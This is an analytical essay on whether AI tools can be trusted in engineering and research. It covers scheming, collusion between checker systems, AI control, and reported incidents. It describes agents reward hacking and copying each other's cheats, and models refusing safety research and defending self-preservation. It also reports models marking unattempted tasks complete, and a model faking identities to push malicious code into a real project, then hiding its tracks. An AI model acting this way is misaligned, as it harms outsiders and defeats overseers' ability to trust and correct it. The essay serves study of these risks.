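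Someone would soon have noticed this mistake, because nobody could prove a false statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than its readers believe is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a consequence of part of the argument. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

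People could check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because it is very short. In the formal version, for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is one half. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a person has to read, including the statements of four related theorems.

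Even so, an early version needed correcting. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Loeffler and Stoll's construction gives it one. When David Loeffler first announced the formal statement, it did not exclude 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the danger. If the artificial value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm, though Loeffler had not planned this.

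The twenty lines also depend on definitions elsewhere. For the Riemann hypothesis, these are in Mathlib, a library that human experts have gone over carefully. The definitions behind other theorems have had less scrutiny. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, according to the Xena blog. The mathematician who writes the blog had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

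A proof can also be correct without people understanding it. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true well before they could explain why. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove.

### Why most designs have no certificate

Some engineering work can have a certificate of this kind. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing any file smaller than about a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. Testing could not establish this for every possible file.

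But a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, which does not require the compressed file to be smaller or the program to finish in a reasonable time. Someone would have to state each of those requirements separately, and a spacecraft or a power station would have thousands. Engineers often discover a requirement only when something goes wrong, as at Oak Ridge, where nobody at the plant knew that a tank of uranium solution could be dangerous.

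A proof also depends on assumptions, and in engineering many of these are about physical things. A proof that Y-12's magnets would work would have depended on the cooling oil being clean. A proof about the separation system on NASA's lost satellites would have relied on the manufacturer's certificate for the strength of the aluminium, so buyers would still have to inspect their suppliers. At Los Alamos, a checker could have confirmed the arithmetic of Feynman's operators but not the measurements they started from.

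Formal methods could still catch some faults that people miss. The heater switches on Apollo 13's oxygen tank did not match the voltage in a later specification. If engineers had written both documents in a formal language, a computer could have detected the conflict. The check would not have revealed that someone had dropped the tank a short distance in the factory.

Lamport and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with their generals. They wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but stating this precisely would have required defining a bad plan. They left that undefined and settled for making sure that the loyal generals all made the same decision by a sensible method, such as a majority vote.

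## The proposal to build from narrow AI tools, and what scheming would change

Lamport's generals could agree on a plan without trusting one another, but someone still had to supply a good one. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, has proposed a way to get good plans from AI systems without having to trust any one of them. People would divide a hard job into bounded tasks, give each to a limited tool, then check the results and combine them. Drexler's fullest account is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

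Most earlier writers had pictured superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, as a single agent that plans and acts on the world to reach its goals. Drexler describes it as a collection of services. One system translates, another writes software, another designs circuits, and some develop new services when people need them. Together they could do whatever a single agent could, but none would need a goal beyond its own task.

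### Dividing up a design

Engineering design, one of Drexler's main examples, is a hard case for him. A useful design system has to know a lot about the world, make plans and discuss them with people, the abilities that writers on AI risk had feared most in a single agent. He answers that design work consists of separate steps.

One component talks to the customers and turns their words and sketches into a rough concept. Another turns the concept into a technical specification while the customers refine what they want. Components then repeatedly propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. The system keeps useful designs in a library. Other tools screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones before anyone builds them, and experience with the product helps with the next design. Drexler expects real systems to divide the work further, because designing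 a computer chip has little in common with designing the structure of an aircraft.

Medical research works in a similar way. Different people run the experiments, model the biology, allocate the funding and treat the patients, and the law requires human oversight of much of this work. AI tools could take over such jobs gradually. Drexler finds it hard to imagine anyone developing all of cancer research as one task, which is his reply to earlier writers who worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on.

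None of these components has the job of improving itself or changing the world at large. Drexler adds that training should discourage such activity, because effort spent on anything else makes a component less efficient at its job. That helps only if the wasted effort is large enough to affect the component's score.

People would still decide what to build. Drexler thinks they would have little reason to hand over the big decisions, since a system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options. He wants developers to train advisory systems to give advice that works well if people take it, without rewarding them for persuading people to take it. An adviser who gains whenever a bridge is built has a reason to understate its cost. Drexler concedes that competition may favour the more persuasive systems anyway, as it already favours sensational news stories over true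 ones.

Groves divided the work at Oak Ridge in a similar way, which suited factories better than research. An integrator who followed Drexler's proposal would have the same difficulty with research, because somebody has to know where to divide a problem before giving out the pieces.

### Tools that check other tools

A large design would contain more pieces than people could check, so AI systems would have to do much of the checking. The worry is that they would cover for each other. Drexler says that around 1990 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish his answer. Drexler included it in the 2019 report and returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

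Drexler's answer draws on elementary game theory. Collusion is harder among many different actors who have few ways to communicate, make one-off decisions and know little about their situation, especially if a single honest critic can spoil the scheme. He argues that good engineering favours these conditions anyway, because anyone who wants good answers will ask several different systems for proposals, have different critics attack those proposals, and limit the connections between components.

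The trust would then come from how the systems are arranged, and no single system would have to be trustworthy. Drexler assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system, which he thinks is reasonable for digital systems.

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) adapted the proposal to large language models, the systems behind the popular chatbots, which had become good at many kinds of work. Some models generate many plans, most of which people discard. Others criticise the plans, and task-oriented systems carry out the chosen one in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. The plans have to be written in a form that other components can act on, so people may be able to read them too. Drexler would reject plans that came with poor explanations.

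He also warned that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A large general model could fill any of the roles. In a related article that year, Drexler argued that language models can readily play such roles. In this version, people give the tools narrow tasks, but the tools may be capable of much more.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 points in support of this, and several apply directly to Drexler's proposal.

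People may not be able to check what a very capable system produces. If it finds a plan they could not have found, the plan probably relies on facts about the world that they do not know, so they cannot work out all its consequences by reading it. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the correct design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

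Yudkowsky's objection is too pessimistic about mathematics, where proof checkers have confirmed proofs that no person had found and hardly anyone could read. Engineering designs are harder to check than proofs because a machine has to work in the world. Still, Kurchatov's physicists confirmed a design they had not invented by testing it piece by piece and then exploding a bomb, and they could have tried again if it had failed. The objection is strongest in the cases Yudkowsky has in mind, where a failure would kill everyone and nobody could learn from it. It is much weaker for a turbine or a drug that people can test before they depend on it.

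Yudkowsky also argues that any system weak enough to be safe is too weak to perform a "pivotal act", an action that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. His example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI developers use, though he says he does not advocate it.

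Most projects do not have to meet this standard. Narrow tools can be well worth using to design a sound power station, for example, even if they do nothing about dangerous AI elsewhere. The objection is much stronger against people who offer narrow tools as a solution to AI risk in general, because one careful project cannot make its competitors take the same care.

Drexler replies that the order of events matters. In 2019 he argued that people would probably have very capable AI services before anyone built a superintelligent agent, and could use them for advice and security. In 2023 he said that safety requires people to deploy systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and admitted that this might take more human coordination than people can easily manage. His proposal avoids the need for one trusted superintelligence, but it relies on companies and governments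 acting together in time, which is also uncertain.

It may be hard to keep AI tools narrow. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever works for red cars works for blue cars too. The same may be true of design, since a system that can find a new way to cool a reactor probably understands a lot of physics that would be useful for other things.

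Yudkowsky's last relevant objection is that AI systems used to check each other could collude, even if their goals differ. Suppose one system designs a machine and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the system that checks the design secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could promise the checker half the universe in return for passing a harmful design. He thinks sufficiently intelligent systems could rely on such promises by reasoning about each other's code. People could not take part in the bargain, because they can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.

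Yudkowsky says that a checker of human-level intelligence could not verify a promise like this, so the argument does not apply to tools of roughly expert ability. Drexler's conditions seem sensible for those tools, provided the tools really differ from each other. Neither writer has evidence about systems far beyond human ability. Drexler bases his conditions on game theory and familiar human arrangements such as auditors and competitors, while Yudkowsky bases his bargain on reasoning about minds that nobody has observed.

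### What scheming requires

Yudkowsky's designer and checker both hide their goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined most carefully whether ordinary training would produce such systems. He wrote *Scheming AIs* (2023) while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* he is now a researcher at Anthropic.

Carlsmith defines scheming more strictly than most people do. For him, a schemer is an AI system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He compares this deception to that of a politician who tells voters how deeply he cares about their favourite issue.

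A system would have to meet three conditions to scheme in this sense. It would have to understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. It would have to care about what happens after the period over which training rewards its results. And it would have to conclude that doing well in training now would help it, or other AI systems, get power and so later achieve what it cares about.

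Carlsmith is concerned mainly because very different goals could lead to the same behaviour. If performing well is a good way to gain power, a system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to do it. Developers could not tell from good performance which goal was behind it. A test of the system's motives might not help either, because a schemer would try to pass it.

He also gives reasons for doubt. Training might keep changing the system's goals even while it played along, so the plan might fail. Working out a strategy and looking for opportunities would take effort, which could make the system perform worse than an honest one. Before it understood its situation, training would penalise it whenever it gave up a reward for a later benefit.

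Carlsmith's gut estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25%. He was considering a system that is somewhat better than human, understands its situation and consistently pursues goals. He also assumed that developers had trained it on long and varied real-world tasks, using the standard methods of 2023. He thought training on shorter tasks would reduce the risk. His estimate is therefore of little use for judging how likely it is that a tool for checking units of measurement is scheming.

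### Whether a narrow tool can scheme

A system trained only to predict the strength of an aluminium alloy from its composition lacks everything that Carlsmith says scheming requires. Its work gives it no information about its own training or the people who will use its answers, and it has no plans that could extend beyond the next prediction.

Such a predictor can still be wrong, and its makers can be dishonest. If someone falsified the measurements it was trained on, its predictions would reproduce the false data, much as Sapa's certificates did. But the dishonest contributor would then be a person, and the buyer would have the usual problem of an untrustworthy supplier.

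Great ability at one task does not change this. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing system, surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. It learned only about the games it played.

Some jobs are harder to do well without broad knowledge of the world. Drexler offers translation as an example of a service that could safely become superhuman, but he also thinks that extensive knowledge of the world could improve it. A system trained only to translate might therefore learn a great deal about people and computers. It would still need long-term goals to scheme, and translating one passage after another seems unlikely to produce them.

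A general model assigned to check units is different. Carlsmith expects advanced systems that do real work while interacting with the public internet to understand their situation by default, because doing so helps them with the work. Giving such a system a dull job does not remove that understanding. Whether it could scheme then depends mainly on its goals, which come from training that took place before it had the job.

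Carlsmith thinks long-term goals are more likely in systems that developers train on long tasks, such as making a lot of money for a company over the next year. Companies have commercial reasons to train systems this way. A company might then use the same model to run a business and to check units. If training had given the model a hidden long-term goal, it would have that goal in both jobs, though checking units would give it fewer opportunities to act on it.

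There is also a case that general models usually have no such goals. The essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that current systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role, and that training differs greatly from the natural selection that shaped animals. This fits much of how people use them, but a role can bring its own goals. Drexler, who sees language models as simulators rather than agents, acknowledged in 2023 that some simulated characters had threatened people they saw as enemies.

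In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were actively scheming. He also suggested that the traits of a dangerous agent might not always occur together, so a system could be good at research without pursuing long-term goals or knowing much about its own situation. Models have since cheated on tasks and misreported their work in tests, but that falls short of scheming in his sense.

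A single-purpose predictor almost certainly can't scheme, but a general model given a narrow assignment might. The assignment still makes the model safer by limiting what it can see and do, but an integrator can't treat it as evidence of the model's goals.

### How much more checking scheming would require

Carlsmith's 2025 essay is about alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. AI companies expect to hand much of this work to AI, according to Transformer. Anthropic argued in 2025 for studying sabotage soon, partly because the AI systems it expected next would take on the first important alignment projects done without close human direction.

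Carlsmith compares reviewing a possible schemer's work to reviewing an employee's. A manager normally looks for mistakes and for attempts to impress the reviewer. That review is no longer good enough if the manager suspects that the employee is trying to make the company fail, because the employee may have designed the damage to stay hidden long after the review. Carlsmith points out that physics and biology have generally not faced much sabotage of this kind, so their good record of finding errors offers only limited reassurance.

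Better review would also not solve the problem of withheld effort, because even a reviewer who recognised every bad result would not receive the good results that a system chose not to produce. The bakery's owner had the same problem with the cook who could have baked eighty cakes.

An integrator also couldn't rely on a contributor's record on similar work, which is ordinarily one of the most useful guides. Carlsmith notes that a schemer might resist in one field and not in another. It could work honestly on engines for years and be dishonest only in research on controlling AI.

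Carlsmith describes three ways to proceed. The systems might not scheme, people might detect and prevent the scheming, or people might use schemers anyway, with very strong checks on what they produce and on everything else they might do. He says this last option should scare people, that their first response should be to look for a different plan, and that any use of it should be temporary. He is less pessimistic about work that people can test by experiment or check by formal methods than about work they can evaluate only by thinking about it.

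Some people have told Carlsmith that any AI capable of serious science would scheme by default. If they are right, Drexler's proposal has a serious problem, because honest tools could do only the easier parts of a design. Carlsmith is not convinced, and remarks that this view implies strong predictions about which kinds of science honest systems can do. The view is hard to test, since a successful schemer would look like an honest researcher.

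A newer objection applies even if the AIs are not scheming. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that honest AIs doing alignment research could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe. They are especially concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.

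Dividing such a task into pieces helps less than one might hope. Some pieces will still require difficult judgement, and experts will disagree about them. Somebody must then combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods do this poorly when the answers are uncertain for related reasons.

They also argue that AI errors may be harder to find than human ones. An AI doing research might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake or look for it. Training adds to the difficulty, because if developers reward work that human judges approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be those the judges miss.

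This weakens the distinction between random and chosen faults, which is important for Apollo's tests. Training on human approval could leave faults that reviewers tend to miss, as if someone had chosen them for that reason, even though no person or machine intended it. Ordinary engineering is less exposed to this problem than the research Bowkis and colleagues discuss, because engineers can often try things and learn from failures.

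### Human spies and AI tools

Regulators have begun to treat AI systems as a kind of insider. CISA's definition of an insider covers only people, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report on dishonest employees and misbehaving models under the same headings of means, motive and opportunity.

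The two lists are very similar under opportunity, where both include access and monitoring, and differ most under motive. Delaney and colleagues ask for vetting procedures and records of security violations for employees. For models, they ask for the results of tests that tempt a model to misbehave, logs of past misbehaviour and attempts to interpret its internal workings.

An AI model has no political past, such as membership in the German Communist Party, for an investigator to discover. Its developers have records of its training, but these do not reveal its goals in the way that party membership suggests a person's loyalties. However, they can test it far more thoroughly than any employer could test a physicist. Carlsmith imagines huge numbers of automated tests that show how a model behaves in many different circumstances. Carlsmith is optimistic about such tests, but explicitly excludes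 models that successfully manipulate the results, which a schemer would try to do.

The wartime spies are also a poor guide to whether a dishonest AI would do good work. Fuchs's calculations were sound as far as anyone could tell, and he needed accurate results to pass on to Moscow. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense would have a similar reason to perform well in training, since it would have to do so to be put into use, but its interests might be different afterwards. Carlsmith is particularly worried about early AI systems that undermine people's efforts to control later ones. A system with that aim would want to spoil the work, whereas Fuchs had no evident reason to want the bomb to fail.

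Delaney and colleagues also consider the possibility that a model might leak its own weights, the numbers produced by training, by copying them to somewhere outside the company. Unlike Fuchs, who carried secrets out of Los Alamos, the model would itself be the secret that leaked.

Punishment did little to deter the spies who acted from conviction. Developers can retrain a model or stop using it, but the threat of retraining may be part of the problem. Carlsmith explains that in the most common story about scheming, a model behaves well in training so that its developers won't change its goals. The threat would then improve the model's behaviour without changing those goals. A bargain like Greenglass's would also be difficult, because people dealing with a possible schemer do not know its goals, while prosecutors knew that Greenglass wanted to protect his wife.

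Compartmentalization might work better on AI tools than it did on people. An Oak Ridge operator talked to his neighbours and read the newspaper after work, whereas a tool can start each job with no memory of the last one and receive only the documents it needs. Drexler relies on this to make collusion harder. But Greenglass learned a good deal about the bomb from the parts he handled, and a general model would have much more background knowledge than a machinist. Yudkowsky doubts that people can keep a very capable system ignorant of its circumstances after training it on enormous amounts of internet text.

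Hiding the purpose of a job also has the same drawback with tools as it had with the workers at Oak Ridge. A tool given no information about the rest of a design may miss a danger even if it is honest.

### Twenty tools or twenty copies

The greatest difference may be how independent one contributor's honesty is of another's. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were exceptions at Los Alamos, where thousands of other people had lived different lives and made their own decisions. Copies of an AI model have the same weights and the same training.

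Suppose an integrator uses 20 different tools, each with an independent 1% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If the 20 tools are instead copies of one model that has a 1% chance of being dishonest, there is a 1% chance that all of them are dishonest and a 99% chance that none are.

Dishonesty would be rarer with copies (1%, compared with 18% for different tools), but the average number of dishonest tools over many such projects would be the same. When dishonesty did occur among different tools, it would usually be in only one of them, and the other 19 might notice it. If the copies were dishonest, there would be no honest tool left to notice.

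The difference matters most when some tools check the others. Suppose ten tools each build one part, the other ten each check one part, and an honest checker always finds a deliberate fault. If the tools are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one builder is dishonest, but its work gets through only if its checker is dishonest too. The chance that both are dishonest is 1 in 10,000 for any one pair, and the chance that this happens in at least one of the ten pairs is about 1 in 1,000. If all 20 tools are copies, the chance of a bad part getting through is 1 in 100, ten times as high, and all ten parts could then be bad.

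This is an extreme example of shared failure, and the 1% is only an illustration. Real copies might behave differently because they had different instructions or information. Tools from separate companies would not be fully independent either, since their developers may have used similar data and methods. Most real projects would be somewhere between the two cases, and nobody knows exactly where.

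The copies could work toward the same goal without conspiring. Fuchs and Hall both helped the Soviet Union without knowing about each other, because they had similar political beliefs. The versions of scheming that worry Carlsmith most include one in which AI systems have similar motives by default. Drexler also lists similar actors with shared histories as a condition that makes collusion easier. His proposal therefore calls for different systems, but the cheapest way to fill 20 roles may be to run the best available model 20 times.

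Bowkis and colleagues describe how the same problem can arise with evidence. An AI system writes ten papers, each giving some reason to think that its successor is safe. If the papers were independent, together they would be very reassuring. But they may all depend on one theory of how AI systems behave, and they could all be wrong if that theory is wrong. A reader could look for shared assumptions, but some would be hard to find, because a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are.

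## How AI systems have behaved as contributors to research and software

By 2026 people were using AI agents for much of their programming and some of their research. An agent is a model that can use software tools and work through many steps without someone directing each one. Researchers could now observe AI contributors at work instead of relying on theory, and they found several kinds of misconduct that an integrator would have to handle in different ways.

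Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow program and measures the result with an automatic test. The agent might make the test report a faster time without speeding up the program. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating on the measure instead of doing the task. The agent might instead break rules to finish the task, for example by speeding up the program with a computer it had no permission to use. It might quietly do less than it could. Or it might be scheming, which means doing any of these things to pursue a hidden aim.

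A better test would stop the first agent, and tighter permissions would stop the second. But a scheming agent would have reason to pass the test and respect the permissions as long as people were watching.

### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents in a team affect each other, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixing the methods and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to get round the test, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. Any agent that passed had therefore cheated, since an honest agent would fail the test or report it.

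Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected by the automatic check. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepted code that passed the tests. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

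Copies of one model may fail together because they share the same training. Vaid's agents also influenced one another after they started work, which is a second reason not to treat such agents as independent. If two agents worked separately and each cheated 7% of the time, both would cheat in about 1 case in 200. If the second agent saw that the first one's cheat had been accepted, and cheated 94% of the time as a result, both would cheat in about 1 case in 15. These estimates are rough because the two percentages come from different experiments.

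Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

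An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when it showed an accepted one.

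Keeping agents apart also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. This is some support for compartmentalization, though it also prevents agents from building on each other's work.

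The automatic check accepted the cheating programs and rejected the honest ones, so an integrator who judged contributors by their pass rate would have promoted the agents that cheated.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments and used a single OpenAI model in 14 of them. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a mixed team would have had at least one honest critic. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. An integrator therefore can't rely only on choosing a trustworthy company.

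In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published a study of how reward hacking in training can lead to broader misalignment. Vaid cites it among several studies suggesting that cheating learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks. If so, a developer who lets a model cheat on programming tests may get a model that is also less reliable at research.

### Research assistants inside an AI company

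The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, studied directly whether models would sabotage research meant to make AI safer. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, and published the results in April 2026 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues).

Each model worked as a research assistant at a simulated AI company. Another AI model played its colleagues and simulated its software tools. The assistant had to help change or monitor the behaviour of a target model, for example by writing training data or summarising experiments. Every task gave the assistant a chance to do the work badly, in ways that would usually leave the target model less changed or closer to the assistant's own values.

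Souly and colleagues varied the conditions to find out what might provoke sabotage. The research had either a safety aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or an ordinary one, such as improving a model's mathematics. The model to be changed was either the assistant itself or a different model, and the assistant worked with a user or alone. For some of the ordinary tasks, the researchers also removed an instruction telling the simulating model to try to bring out misbehaviour.

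There was no confirmed sabotage in any condition. An AI grader flagged a small number of cases, but human reviewers judged every case they sampled to be a false alarm. The assistants had usually given reasonable explanations for imperfect work.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with safety research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. The purpose of the research mattered most, and whether the assistant was working on itself made no overall difference. Some refusals had a reasonable basis, as when an assistant replied that an AI system should not take part in its own training without human approval. Others were more awkward for safety researchers because the assistants defended a model's self-preservation as valid in some circumstances. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the simulation, when a researcher asked it to format text describing the study's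 scenarios.

An open refusal is much easier for an integrator to deal with than sabotage, because the integrator can give the job to someone else. But when Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 worked without a user, they often marked tasks as complete without attempting them. A system that only counted completed tasks would include these, though someone who read the record would probably notice that the work had not been done.

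The models sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. When the simulation contained ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly distinguish it from real use. They identified the sabotage scenarios as simulations more easily because the stakes were higher than in everyday work.

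The case study is good evidence that these four models did not sabotage research often or clumsily. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker evidence about a model that would sabotage research only when sure of escaping detection. The study also depends on graders who can recognise sabotage. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) that human auditors did not do significantly better than chance at telling deliberately faulty safety research from honest work.

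### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well newer models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse to see the most the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

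During a test, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

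The people behind Jia Tan had put similar pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils over a much longer period. The model's known aim was to solve the challenge AISI had given it, and nobody has shown that it had any other. This is a clear case of breaking rules to finish a task, with a good deal of deception. A background check for divided loyalties, like those the FBI carried out after 1946, would have found nothing to object to.

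AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

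AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led Mythos 5 to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended limits, and nobody had told it not to deceive outsiders. But it also exceeded the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

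Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the journalist Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks" (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). She thought that talk of an AI going rogue hid the human decisions that had made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, took it more seriously because similar behaviour had appeared at several companies, all with large financial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's point explains why the model attacked something, but not why it attacked a stranger. The replays are relevant to that second question.

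### What the replays found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it submitted the malicious code. A simulator supplied the responses, so nothing reached the internet. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their earlier work, and the researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the model's summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

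With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even with all 16, it carried on with the attack in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. For an integrator, a model's correct answer about how to act is therefore poor evidence of how it will act during a job.

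All of the seven models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. Mythos 5 also gave more bad reasons than the other models for thinking that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants.

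All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported a conclusion that let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 was more capable than other Anthropic models that made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability does not explain its errors. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

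Eight models went through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a stated target and some outsiders the model was not supposed to touch.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
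| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it did not expect an attack to work. It might behave worse if attacking were easier or if it were more capable.

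Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two organisations' disagreement over whether training had improved the models or they had become better at noticing tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues declined to credit the improvement to alignment. Opus 5.5 also behaved well in Vaid's experiments on a different kind of misconduct, which is some evidence of real improvement, unless it recognised those as tests too.

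### Other unauthorised actions by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its own testing in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then it got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

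A third model, which Anthropic used only internally, stopped in the original run as soon as it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the run.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' accounts of what they believed. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier part of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that they had been reckless about harm. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight.

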